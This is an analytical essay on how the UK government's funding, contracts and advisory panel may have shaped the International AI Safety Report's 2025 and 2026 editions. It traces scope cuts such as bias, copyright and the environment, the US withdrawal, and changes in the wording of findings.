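Suppose that ministers had disliked the direction of the 2026 report. What they could lawfully have done about it depends on the date.

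Before 29 January 2025 they could have chosen another Chair. DSIT's case for hiring Mila rested mainly on Bengio, so a new Chair would also have removed the main reason for hiring Mila. That could have changed the writers' employer and probably many of the writers.

From February to May 2025, Bengio was in post and planning had begun, with two advisers to the Chair, but DSIT had not yet signed the contract for the new edition. It could not sign until 2 June, after a short standstill period in which other suppliers could object. Until then, DSIT could have cut the budget or dropped the project without breaking a contract. The planning phase lasted until July, so Bengio may have chosen the narrower scope between February and May, when DSIT's bargaining position was strongest.

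There is no evidence that anyone in government used this position. DSIT's April notice listed determining the "final scope" among the Chair's tasks. DSIT then signed for the full £720,000, which it could have done out of respect for the Chair's choice or because it was happy with that choice.

Once the contract had started, the government would have found it harder to apply pressure openly. British government contracts commonly let the buyer withdraw after giving notice, though the published contract notices do not show whether this one did. Cancelling it in the autumn of 2025 would have meant explaining the decision to more than 30 governments and organisations with nominees on the panel, and to India, which was about to host the summit. Moving AISI staff to other work would have attracted less attention and needed nobody's consent outside the ministry. Losing a few experienced people shortly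 before a deadline could have delayed the report.

Ministers could no longer change the text after publication on 3 February 2026, but they could end the arrangement by doing nothing, because Bengio's term and the Mila contract both expired eight weeks later, on 31 March. A government may never be asked why it let a contract expire, though it would have to defend cancelling one.

The short contracts give the ministry little power over an edition that is nearly finished but a lot of power over whether there is another one. This could affect the text if the people in charge soften a finding to keep the series going. Bengio does not need the work, but he appears to care about the report, and that can also make someone cautious. Mila employees whose jobs may depend on the next contract could be cautious too. A contract covering three editions would not have removed this pressure, but it would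 have given ministers fewer occasions to apply it.

### After March 2026

There is no public sign of a new contract with Mila, a budget for another edition or an extension of Bengio's term beyond March 2026. As of November 2025, DSIT's procurement record for the second contract contained only the notices from April and May. DSIT published its first notice for the 2026 report more than nine months before the report came out. On the same timetable, a notice for an early 2027 edition would have appeared in the spring of 2026.

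The government may have found another way to pay, such as a grant, which would not appear among the procurement notices. Or the government may have wanted to wait for the UN panel, or lost track of the matter when it divided up DSIT's functions in July, a change the Cabinet Office announced. A lapse in funding would therefore not prove that ministers were unhappy with the 2026 report.

There is no public record of a direct payment for the report from Canada or any other government with a seat on the panel. Canada would be an obvious country to share the cost, since Bengio and Mila are both in Montreal, and it already helps indirectly by funding Bengio's research post, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the announcement of a renewed agreement in October, covers technical standards, information sharing, and cooperation between the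 two countries' AI institutes, but does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

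## What the advisory panel's record shows

According to public records, only Britain pays for the report, but more than 30 governments and organisations comment on the drafts through the Expert Advisory Panel. Defenders of the report's independence can argue that having so many official readers makes the text hard for any one of them to slant. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on an international law blog, describes the report as carefully crafted to establish both scientific and political consensus. The panel's membership, its one published dissent and the departure of the United States help test that argument about independence.

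### Who gets a seat

Britain largely decided which countries would have seats on Bengio's advisory panel when it chose which countries to invite to the Bletchley summit. According to the government's July 2025 membership list, every national seat belongs to a country invited to that summit. China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia therefore have seats, while Russia, South Africa and Argentina do not.

Each government chooses its own nominee to the panel. Under rules the UK government published in 2024, the secretariat forms the panel with the nations concerned, and the membership comes up for review after each AI summit. The rules do not require nominees to be scientists, and they neither limit how long nominees serve nor exclude people who work for a minister.

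Many governments have chosen their own staff to sit on the panel. The table sorts the members named in Bengio's 2025 report, and those on the July list for the next edition, by their main post.

| Main post | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National ministries and public agencies | 15 | 15 |
| EU, OECD and UN | 3 | 3 |
| Universities and research institutes | 8 | 7 |
| Companies | 3 | 2 |
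| Other bodies | 4 | 4 |
| Vacant | 0 | 2 |

In January 2025, officials held 18 of the panel's 33 seats, more than twice as many as academics. The number of officials is arguably higher, because the "other bodies" include a Dutch council and a Ukrainian expert committee that advise on government policy.

Some members are hard to classify. Andrea Monti, the Italian member, was listed under a university in the interim report and as a legal expert for a government undersecretary in the 2025 report. Bronwyn Fox, the Australian member, moved from the national science agency to a university. The July list gives the South Korean member, a professor in Seoul, the Nigerian member's job title, presumably because of a copying error. The table counts the professor as an academic.

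Some officials are also distinguished scientists, such as Mona Nemer, Canada's Chief Science Advisor. But a ministry can tell its employees what position to take on a draft, while a professor with a permanent post can usually ignore such a request.

According to the July list, members also "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Antonio Krüger, the German member, did so when the 2026 edition came out. In *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a press release from DFKI, the research centre he runs, he called for a German AI safety institute that would continuously advise the federal government. The writers could not have put that recommendation in the report, but the ban does not stop panel members from making it themselves. Having to promote the report may also affect how members review drafts, since it gives them a reason to want a text that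 will be welcome at home.

### The British seat

Britain's seat on the panel has passed from an adviser to the whole government to one in DSIT, the ministry that commissioned the report. When the UK government presented the panel in February 2024, its nominee was Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and she still held the seat when the interim report came out that May. By January 2025, Chris Johnson, DSIT's Chief Scientific Adviser, had replaced her. He was still a member for the 2026 edition, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists him as an author.

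The change from McLean to Johnson was probably routine. AI was DSIT's responsibility, and Johnson is a computer scientist, whereas McLean is a mathematical biologist. The change also came before the Paris refusal and the renaming of AISI, so those decisions cannot explain it.

DSIT still had a part in almost every stage of the project, from the Chair's appointment to the comments on the drafts. When Johnson sent in comments, people from an institute in the same ministry might collate them. McLean would have brought a British view from outside DSIT.

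The panel's comments are unpublished, so there is no public evidence of whether Johnson pressed for any change to the text. DSIT no longer exists, so if there is another edition, Britain will need to choose a new nominee or at least update Johnson's job title.

### Ireland's dissent

Bengio's interim report ends with a short section called "Differing views". Ciarán Seoighe, an executive at Ireland's public research funder, was the only one of the 32 panel members to use it, and he submitted two notes.

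The first was about tone. Seoighe found the report "excessively negative". He accepted that it described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

In the second, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and to cover regulatory approaches as well as technical fixes. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys a system, and called the absence of these assessments "a significant omission".

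The dissent is weak evidence of British influence. Neither note accuses Britain of anything. A gloomy report with little on human rights suited Britain's Bletchley agenda, but one might also expect such a report from scientists whom Bengio had chosen and who had about six months to write about risks.

Seoighe was more content with the next edition. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), he defended its focus on what could go wrong, saying policymakers could use the list of risks to decide on their own rules. He described himself as a conduit for Irish experts, who had insisted on including AI's effects on fundamental rights. He said Ireland had objected to earlier drafts on this point and "the team in the UK" had dealt with it in later versions.

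The phrase is odd because the Chair and the Scientific Lead both worked at Mila in Montreal. The secretariat coordinates edits after the panel has commented, so Seoighe may have meant only the British staff who answered his messages. If he meant that they decided what to change, that would conflict with the Chair's authority over the wording. An offhand remark in an interview can't establish which he meant, but it suggests that at least one panel member saw the British office as the place where objections were resolved.

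Ireland also gained a senior adviser, Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin. She does not appear in the interim report but is listed in the next two editions. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that Leavy had joined the core writing group, which overstates her formal role.

### Why later editions record no dissent

The 2025 and 2026 reports have no section of differing views, but some panel members may still have disagreed with parts of them.

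The 2024 rules still applied to the 2025 report, so members should have been able to record a dissent. Seoighe's account suggests that the writers responded to at least some objections by changing the text. Reviews ought to work this way, but readers never learn what the dispute was about.

For the 2026 report, it is less clear whether panel members had the right to publish a disagreement and didn't use it, or didn't have that right. The dispute procedure covered only the first two publications. The government's page on Bengio's panel still states that dissenting views can be noted in the report, but the description of the review process at the front of the 2026 report mentions feedback from the panel and no right to publish a disagreement.

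Officials also have reasons not to object publicly. A ministry employee's published objection looks like their government's position, and they may need permission to make it. Raising the point privately is easier and perhaps more effective.

The silence about the 2026 report's narrower scope is the most surprising. Ireland had asked in 2024 for more on society and human rights, and two years later the report left out bias and privacy altogether. By then the geneticist Aoife McLysaght had taken over the Irish seat. She may have accepted Bengio's argument that the UN panel would cover the broader concerns, or she may not have shared Seoighe's view.

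### The American withdrawal

The strongest known disagreement with the 2026 report came from the United States, which left no note of dissent. When the report came out, Bengio confirmed to a journalist that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The US Department of Commerce, whose staff had held the American seat since 2024, did not respond to the journalist's request for an explanation.

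The earlier American support came from the Biden administration. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim and 2025 reports. The 2025 report was completed under President Biden and came out nine days after Donald Trump took office. The Trump administration did not leave the panel immediately. The July 2025 list gives the American seat to Abby Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, and marks only the Australian and Philippine seats as awaiting a nomination.

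It is not clear when the US withdrew. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in October, still counts 30 countries on the panel. So does the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November, although someone may have copied the number from the first. On 3 February 2026 the US was missing from the list of nominating countries. The US therefore probably withdrew in the last two or three months before publication, when the text must have been nearly complete.

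The episode shows that a government could reject the report without stopping its publication. The US is home to most of the leading AI developers, so its support mattered more to the project than almost any other country's. Bengio published the report without US support, in time for the summit in India.

The written rules don't require anyone to sign anything, yet Bengio spoke of a government declining to sign, which implies that governments had to agree before the report could name them as supporters. This gives them something to bargain with. An official could offer to keep her country on the list if the Chair changed a certain paragraph, and the Chair would have to decide whether the country's support was worth the change.

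It is unknown whether American officials made such an offer. Their comments are not public, so it is also unknown whether the writers adopted any of them or softened passages in the hope of keeping US support. The withdrawal may have had little to do with the text. The Trump administration left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, and this withdrawal could be part of the same retreat from international bodies.

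The 2026 report does not mention the departure. Its opening pages refer to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". That is correct, since there were 29 countries and three organisations, but a quick reader could easily take it to mean over 30 countries. The abstract that Bengio and colleagues posted three weeks later gives the number of nations as 29. To find out which country had left, readers had to compare the lists.

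Britain had sided with the US over the Paris statement a year earlier, but a British minister still wrote a foreword to the report after the US had declined to back it. Britain evidently did not make American approval a condition of publication. This is modest evidence against the worry that Britain, as host, would compromise the report to protect its relations with the US, although it does not rule out earlier concessions in the drafts.

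### Whether thirty governments dilute the influence of one

The argument that other governments outnumber Britain on the panel is most convincing for the report's wording. If Britain wanted a sentence that flattered its own approach to regulation, the other governments would gain nothing from it, and some of their nominees would probably object.

Of the 32 panel members for the 2026 edition, 25 had also served for the 2025 report, while most of the British secretariat staff were new. The returning members had read the 2025 report in draft and were well placed to notice what was missing from the 2026 edition.

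The panel's members do not have equal time or expert help for reviewing drafts. Some probably read a long technical draft in their spare time, and Seoighe relied on a few professors for expertise. Johnson could in principle consult the staff of AISI, one of the world's largest government teams working on the safety of advanced AI. A detailed British comment with references may therefore have more influence than Britain's share of the panel suggests.

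Having many governments on the panel also helps only where they want different things. Many of them hope that AI will raise growth, rely on voluntary agreements with developers or use AI for surveillance and defence. If a finding embarrasses most governments, having thirty of them on the panel offers no protection against British pressure to weaken it, because the others may be pressing for the same change. This limit matters because officials hold more than half of the seats.

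British ministers alone decide the budget and appointments, and the panel does very little to limit their control. The 29 other nations could have protested, withdrawn their nominees or offered to pay, but the rules gave them no say in these decisions. A panel that shared the cost or had to approve a new Chair would reduce Britain's influence much more than one that only comments on drafts.

Every government on the panel is a possible source of pressure as well as a check on Britain, as the American case shows most clearly. Bengio had to consider about thirty governments, whereas a British university writing the report alone would have had to worry about one.

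### Companies and civil society as reviewers

Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but the exclusion did not apply to the people whom governments nominated. Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, sat on the panel from the start, as Landi (2024) reported in *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. So did the Mexican and Philippine members, who both worked for smaller technology companies. None of the three companies was a leading developer of general-purpose AI, so the conflict was milder than it would have been with OpenAI or Google. But a government could still give a company access that Bengio had denied to the industry.

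In the interim report, Bengio said he wanted to hear from companies for the next edition because they had driven most of the recent advances and produced some of the risk research that the writers cited. He also wanted to hear from more civil society organisations. The UK government supported the change in its May 2024 press release, arguing that the feedback would help the report keep pace with the technology.

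Both lists of reviewers then grew.

| Reviewers | 2025 report | 2026 report | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 14 | 18 | 11 |
| Civil society organisations | 19 | 30 | 18 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions. OpenAI is listed as a reviewer only for 2026. Its absence from the 2025 list was odd, since Bengio had added a note to that year's report about test results from OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI signed its memorandum with the British government between the two editions, but there is no sign that this was connected to the invitation. OpenAI makes some of the leading AI systems that the report covers, which was a good reason to consult it regardless.

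The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 report, but the 2026 list of reviewers includes no Chinese companies, although China's nominee remained on the panel. The American companies, including the largest developers, stayed on the list even though their government withdrew and its nominee left the panel. Bengio and colleagues do not explain how they chose the companies or say whether Zhipu declined.

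The British share of civil society reviewers has fallen. In the interim report, the secretariat thanked five organisations for comments, all of them British. In the 2025 report, five of the 19 civil society reviewers were well-known British bodies, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society. The same five were among the 30 organisations that reviewed the 2026 report, and the newcomers included groups from Africa and Asia. Britain would hardly have let its own organisations become such a small minority if it had wanted to use the civil society review to steer the text.

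Panel members may have suggested many of the reviewers. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), four Australian organisations contributed to that edition. Two Israeli organisations and one each from New Zealand and Türkiye also took part, and all four countries have seats on the panel. If their panel nominees proposed reviewers from home, the British staff did not choose the reviewers alone, but governments had some influence over who reviewed the draft.

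The 2026 list uses the term "civil society" broadly. It includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. At least five of the listed organisations also employed writers of the report: the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Carnegie Endowment and SaferAI. The writers' colleagues may have reviewed chapters carefully, but they were not complete outsiders.

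Company reviewers saw the consolidated draft at the same stage as the panel, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Neither the comments nor the replies are public, so readers cannot tell whether a developer got a more positive description of its product or a civil society group got a warning strengthened.

The 2026 report also thanks about 70 informal reviewers by name but does not list their employers. They include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, and Kobi Hackenburg, who has researched AI persuasion at AISI. Readers who do not recognize the names cannot tell from the list which reviewers worked for a company the report assesses, or for AISI, which helps to produce it.

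## Which risks each edition covers

The tables of contents show which risks the writers kept, dropped and added from one edition to the next.

### The three risk chapters

The table lists every risk that had its own section. For the two full editions, it gives each section's length in pages, counted from its first page to the start of the next section.

| Section | Interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
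|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content (2026: also criminal activity) | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | Yes | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Bias | Yes | 8 | None |
| Global AI research divide | Yes | 4 | None |
| Market concentration | Yes | 5 | None |
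| Environment | Yes | 11 | None |
| Privacy | Yes | 5 | None |
| Copyright | Yes | 5 | None |
| Human autonomy | None | None | 7 |
| Open-weight models | None | 8 | Moved to another chapter |
| Total | | 95 | 51 |

Bengio's interim report covered the same 13 risks as the 2025 report, but in 22 pages instead of 87. Bias, for example, had about two pages in the interim report and eight in the 2025 report. Labour came to power and Kyle commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan between the two editions, but no risk lost its section. All the cuts came between the 2025 and 2026 reports.

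The six sections that disappeared filled about 38 of the 95 pages in the 2025 risk chapter, or 40%. One of them, on the environment, was the longest in the chapter. A second section on privacy also disappeared, from the 2025 chapter on risk management, where it spent six pages on technical methods for protecting privacy. The one new section, on human autonomy, deals with people's ability to make informed choices. It covers the weakening of critical thinking among people who rely on AI and the "AI companion" apps that tens of millions of people now use.

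Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the narrower scope in a footnote to the 2026 report, writing that the 2025 edition also addressed "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". They list four of the six risks but leave out the global research divide and market concentration, which had nine pages between them in 2025. "Such as" keeps the sentence accurate, but a reader who relied on it would not learn that the writers had also dropped the question of which companies and countries control the technology.

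In a foreword to the 2026 report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, names "concentration of power" among the challenges that the edition reviews, but the risk chapter has no section on it. He may have missed this, perhaps because he worked from an earlier outline, or he may have been thinking of shorter passages elsewhere in the report.

### What the page counts can and cannot show

British policy turned toward security in 2025. If the report followed, the change would most likely show in the sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks. Those sections got shorter, but the rest of the risk chapter shrank proportionally more, so their share of it rose sharply.

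| Cyberattacks plus biological and chemical risks | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 16 | 14 |
| Share of the whole risk chapter | 17% | 27% |
| Share of the seven risks covered in both editions | 33% | 32% |

The last row shows that the balance among the risks kept in both editions hardly changed. The share of the whole chapter rose only because the 2026 edition dropped so much else. The same is true of malicious use in general, which also includes fake content and manipulation. Its four sections took up 26 pages in both editions, which was 27% of the chapter in 2025 and 51% in 2026.

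The 2026 report therefore has a chapter that is half about malicious use, which may well affect what a busy official remembers. But it gives the host's security priorities no more room than before. Of the seven risks it kept, the labour market lost the most pages and manipulation gained the most.

Page counts are a crude measure. The editions have different layouts, so a page of one may hold more words than a page of the other. A section's share of its edition is therefore more reliable than its change in length between editions. Page counts also don't measure how alarming a section is or how good its evidence is, so five pages on job losses could be blunter than nine.

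A subject that loses its section can still appear elsewhere in the report. In the opening of their first chapter, Bengio and colleagues note that current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, which is a form of bias. They also report that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Stephen Casper, who led the 2026 section on technical safeguards, said in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) that there was no hard line between what was in scope and what was out, and that the writers had to deal with this throughout. Still, a risk mentioned only in passing doesn't get the summary, evidence gaps and list of challenges for policymakers that come with a section.

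### Who left and who stayed

The writing group changed along with the contents. The interim report had 15 writers besides its lead writer, and all of them stayed for the 2025 report, when the group grew to 28. That continuity is unsurprising, since the two editions were stages of one project. Turnover was high over the next year. Only 13 of the 28 returned for the 2026 report, including four of the original 15.

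Neither full edition lists who wrote which section. Casper's case suggests that people mostly wrote about what they knew, since technical safeguards are his own research field. On that assumption, the published work of those who left is a rough guide, and it matches five of the six dropped topics:

- Deborah Raji is known for audits that exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and Hoda Heidari for research on fairness in machine learning.
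- Emma Strubell measured the energy that it takes to train language models.
- Florian Tramèr showed that models can leak private information from their training data.
- Shayne Longpre traces where training data comes from and under what licences.
- Chinasa T. Okolo studies AI in Africa and other parts of the Global South.

These departures are what one would expect after the change in scope, whoever made it, because a project that drops its section on energy use has no work for a specialist in energy use. But some people whose subjects stayed in the report also left, including Mantas Mazeika and Julian Michael, who work on the safety of advanced models, and Ben Garfinkel, who works on how to govern them. Garfinkel and two other former writers, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, returned as informal reviewers in 2026, so at least some of the 15 remained on good terms with the project.

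Whoever chose the writers and advisers also seems not to have been trying to keep the subject of bias out of the report. Several of the 20 new writers come from organisations concerned with severe risks, such as Apollo Research, Forethought and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. But the new writers also include Usman Gohar, who has published on fairness in machine learning, and Tiancheng Hu, who has published on social bias in language models. Susan Leavy, who studies gender bias in AI, remained a senior adviser.

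Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the broad 2025 edition as lead writer and scientific lead, advised Bengio from February to July 2025, while his team planned the narrow edition. They may have argued for the cuts or against them.

### What British officials would have cut

If officials in London had chosen the cuts themselves, they would have included bias, because the government had just said publicly that AISI would no longer focus on it. They would also have included copyright, for reasons discussed below. The eleven pages on AI's environmental harms did not help the government's plans for special data centre zones. Ministers were also negotiating partnerships with some of the largest developers, which gave them a motive for dropping market concentration.

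The other two cuts are harder to explain this way. Britain had no obvious reason to object to the section on the global research divide, which was among the shortest in the chapter. A government that wants more data to flow might want the privacy section removed, but not urgently.

The sections that stayed are even harder to explain by government influence. An official worried about growth would have wanted to remove the section on job losses, since it could turn voters against AI much faster than a section on where the world's research takes place. The writers kept it, though they shortened it to five pages. They also kept loss of control, an awkward subject for ministers without an AI law, and its share of the chapter rose from 11% to 16%. An official responsible for security would have asked for more pages on weapons and hacking, and would have had little reason to propose the new section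 on loneliness and critical thinking.

It is weak evidence of British influence that four of the six cuts fit a British motive, because a determined critic could use growth or security to explain cutting almost any section. The section on fake content has a new title that includes criminal activity. This change is in line with AISI's new work on criminal misuse, but the title also describes what people were by then doing with the technology.

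### The copyright dispute

Copyright is the best single test of the host's influence, because the government was in a public fight over it at the time. On 17 December 2024, ministers opened a consultation on whether AI developers should be free to train their models on copyrighted works. Their preferred option would have allowed this unless the owner of a work had opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against it. In May and June 2025, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to amend a bill so that developers would have to disclose which works they had used, and each time the government had the Commons reverse the vote. The bill passed in June without the disclosure rule, though ministers had to promise Parliament reports on the subject within nine months.

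DSIT, which was paying for Bengio's report, was one of the departments running the consultation, and Kyle was responsible for the legislation. The fight was also at its worst during the planning of the 2026 edition, so the timing fits a suspicion of interference.

The previous edition supports the opposite conclusion. Bengio's team finished the 2025 report twelve days before the government's consultation opened, and the ministry published it at the end of January with the section on copyright infringement intact. Ministers could have asked for a delay until the consultation closed in February, but they evidently tolerated the five awkward pages. The dispute had not yet reached its height, however.

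The test is inconclusive because copyright was dropped along with five other topics. If only copyright had been dropped, the host's influence would have been the leading explanation. Keeping copyright while dropping the other five would have been good evidence of the Chair's independence. But a scope limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities would probably have excluded copyright even without musicians' complaints, since the legal question is much the same for weak and strong models.

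The project also lost copyright expertise among its reviewers. Shutterstock, an image library that earns its money from licensing, reviewed the 2025 report but is not on the 2026 list. Its absence fits both accounts equally well, because an image library would have little to comment on in a report without a copyright section.

### Leaving the topics to the UN panel

In the 2026 foreword, Bengio justifies the narrower scope by saying that it complements other efforts, including the UN panel. The idea is older than the change in British policy. In August 2024, six months before ministers renamed AISI, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved. A separate body, led mainly by independent scientists, would publish a narrower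 one every year on the risks of advanced AI. The paper argued that a single organisation could not be fast, rigorous and inclusive at once.

Several of the people behind this proposal had links to the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 report lists Claire Dennis as a member of the secretariat at AISI, and Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer were among the writers in 2026. The idea was therefore circulating among people close to the project well before the planning phase. Dennis worked in the British half of the secretariat, at least for a time, so this explanation does not entirely rule out a role for the host government.

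The proposal is not quite the same as the cuts of 2026, however. Pouget and colleagues called the interim report "intentionally narrow", although it had sections on bias, privacy and copyright. They meant that Bengio's team had left out other kinds of AI, such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. A report could stay narrow in this sense and still cover the bias of general-purpose AI. They also expected a narrow scope to frustrate countries that cared more about sharing in the benefits of AI, and thought that Britain and the United States might object if a broader scope diluted the discussion of risk. On their account, Britain already had an interest in a narrow scope in 2024, before it turned to growth and security.

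The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) unevenly covers the risks that Bengio's team stopped covering. If the two projects really divided the work, the UN panel should have covered those risks.

| Dropped topic | Treatment in the UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|
| Market concentration | A section of its own, with figures on chips, cloud services and computing power |
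| Global research divide | A section of its own, on countries' capacity to influence how AI develops |
| Environment | Part of a section on security and systems, and the subject of a planned brief |
| Bias | Short passages |
| Privacy | No section of its own |
| Copyright | No section of its own |

The panel gives the most space to the two topics that the 2026 footnote leaves out. It reports, for instance, that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and that single companies control 80% or more of the market at several steps in the supply chain. It gives the environment only one bullet point, on energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, whereas the 2025 report gave it eleven pages.

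*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists AI and the environment among the subjects of the panel's next briefs, and the United Nations (2026) has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. Until then, governments that want a detailed international review of privacy or copyright in general-purpose AI have to use the 2025 edition. Its writers stopped work in December 2024, which leaves a serious gap in a field that moves this fast.

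The UN's member states agreed in September 2024 to set up a panel, so Bengio's team knew during the planning phase that one was likely. But the General Assembly did not create it until August 2025, a month after that phase ended, so the team was leaving topics to a body that had no members yet and could not promise to cover them. The panel's members do not mention any agreed division of topics when they explain how their work differs from other assessments.

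The two reports also overlap a good deal. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a July 2026 meeting of policy experts noticed that both covered labour markets, biosecurity, individual autonomy, deepfakes and cyberattacks. The overlap on autonomy matters most here, because a team that wanted to leave the broader social effects of AI to the UN would be unlikely to add a new section on one of them.

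The projects share people, which supports Bengio's explanation. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and Mila says that several others from its community contributed to the preliminary report. The panel's members include Heidari, one of the writers who left after 2025, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers on the 2026 report. Pouget and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, with the two bodies sharing experts and staff.

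Bengio is also still interested in at least one of the dropped topics. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published with the 2026 report, he worried that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies and that politicians could use it to entrench themselves. He thought that these issues got too little attention. This is a strange complaint from the Chair of a report that had just dropped its section on market concentration, unless he expected to deal with the subject elsewhere. The panel he co-chairs covered it five months later.

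### Usefulness to policymakers

In the foreword, Bengio presents the narrower scope as one of several changes that make the report "more useful and accessible". Officials have little time, and a shorter text on the most uncertain questions might help them more than a comprehensive one. The changes in length and content fit this aim. The three main chapters shrank from 185 pages to 130 and gained practical material, including forecasts, four scenarios for 2030 and a section on how societies can absorb the harm that AI does.

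It is less clear why usefulness would require these particular cuts. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told The AI Policy Podcast that the team had concentrated on frontier models, where uncertainty was perhaps highest and the effects could be very severe. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that policymakers face the hardest choices "where scientific understanding is thinnest". But they kept the section on AI-generated media, where they say the evidence is now robust, and cut the one on environmental costs, which are uncertain partly because companies publish so little about them. They also covered companion apps, which do not need the most capable models, but cut the section on bias, although the most capable models can be biased.

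Policymakers were also working on some of the dropped topics. Copyright was before Parliament in Britain and before the courts in the United States. In the consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The 2025 report's section on the global research divide was probably its closest coverage of capacity-building, and dropping it made the 2026 edition less useful to many of the governments in that consultation.

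The report became more useful to governments that test frontier models and worry about weapons and cyberattacks, and Britain is the leading example. If the secretariat still advised the Chair on presentation, as under the 2024 rules, British officials were well placed to describe what policymakers needed, and would naturally have thought of the policymakers they knew. Their advice could have affected which risks the report covered without anyone mentioning copyright or bias. Such influence would be hard to tell apart from good editorial advice, even for the people giving it.

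### The missing record of the consultation

Of the three explanations, the division of labour with the UN panel has the most evidence. Pouget and colleagues had published the idea before British policy changed, and the panel has since taken up at least part of what the report dropped. But this explanation accounts poorly for the changes in coverage of privacy and copyright, and for the new section on autonomy. Usefulness explains why the report got shorter, but not which sections were cut. Pressure from the British government would explain the changes in coverage of bias and copyright at least as well as either of the other explanations, but there is no direct evidence of it. The explanations are also compatible. Bengio may have wanted to leave some topics to the UN, and the ministry may have welcomed their removal.

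A record of the "extensive consultation" that Bengio mentions in the foreword could settle much of this, but none appears to have been published. The 2026 report does not give the number of people consulted, the dates or the questions they were asked. It is also unclear whether they could comment on each of the six topics or only on the general idea of a narrower report. The UN dialogue, by contrast, received more than 1,500 written submissions, and outsiders know how the different groups ranked their priorities.

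The government gave no public hint of the change while it was happening. In its notice about Bengio's advisory panel, which it last updated in the final month of the planning phase, it said only that the second publication "will build on the content of the first". Perhaps the official who updated the list of members did not know about the narrower scope, or Bengio had not yet decided on it. Bengio's office could still publish a list of the people consulted, with dates and a summary of their advice, which would show whether anyone at DSIT or AISI had proposed any of the six cuts.

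## How the findings and forewords compare with British policy

Both full editions of the report, by Bengio and colleagues, cover five topics that matter to British policy: loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, the labour market and open-weight models. For each topic, the table pairs a key statement from the 2025 report with the closest statement in the 2026 report.

| Topic | 2025 report | 2026 report | Change |
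|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | "growing but currently limited risks" | "strong evidence" that criminals and state-backed groups use AI | Stronger |
| Biological and chemical risks | AI instructions that "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD" | "detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons" | Better evidenced, milder wording |
| Loss of control | "modest advancement" in the relevant capabilities | "early signs of relevant capabilities" | Better evidenced, milder on likelihood |
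| Labour market | "many people could lose their current jobs" | "no effect on overall employment", but signs of harm to early-career workers | Weaker overall, more specific |
| Open-weight models | "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" | "cannot be recalled once released" | Nearly the same, with more evidence |

### Cyberattacks and weapons

The warning about cyberattacks changed most, in response to events. In January 2025, Bengio's team wrote that attackers were only beginning to use general-purpose AI, and that no published system had broken into a real network on its own. In the First Key Update that October, they cited AI companies' reports that criminal and state-linked groups were using the companies' models to study known software flaws and write hacking tools. A month later, one developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an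 intrusion. The 2026 report cites this case.

This suited a government that had just made cyberattacks a priority of the renamed AISI. But the writers also avoided making the threat sound as alarming as they could have. They found no report of an AI system carrying out a complete real-world attack without human help, and did not know whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. One system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students, then solved none of the problems in a professional one. The writers thought AI had probably contributed less than other causes to the theft of data and passwords.

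The First Key Update cited a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. The 2026 report's section on cyberattacks does not repeat the forecast. Writers who wanted to please British security officials would probably have kept it.

One sentence in the 2026 executive summary goes further than its evidence, saying that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". According to the main text, the competition's organisers had planted those flaws, and the First Key Update had called them "synthetic" in October. The agent also found some flaws that the organisers had not planted, but nobody can know what share of all the real flaws it found. The error makes the risk look greater in the part of the report that officials are most likely to read. It probably came from careless shortening, since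 the correct version is in the same report.

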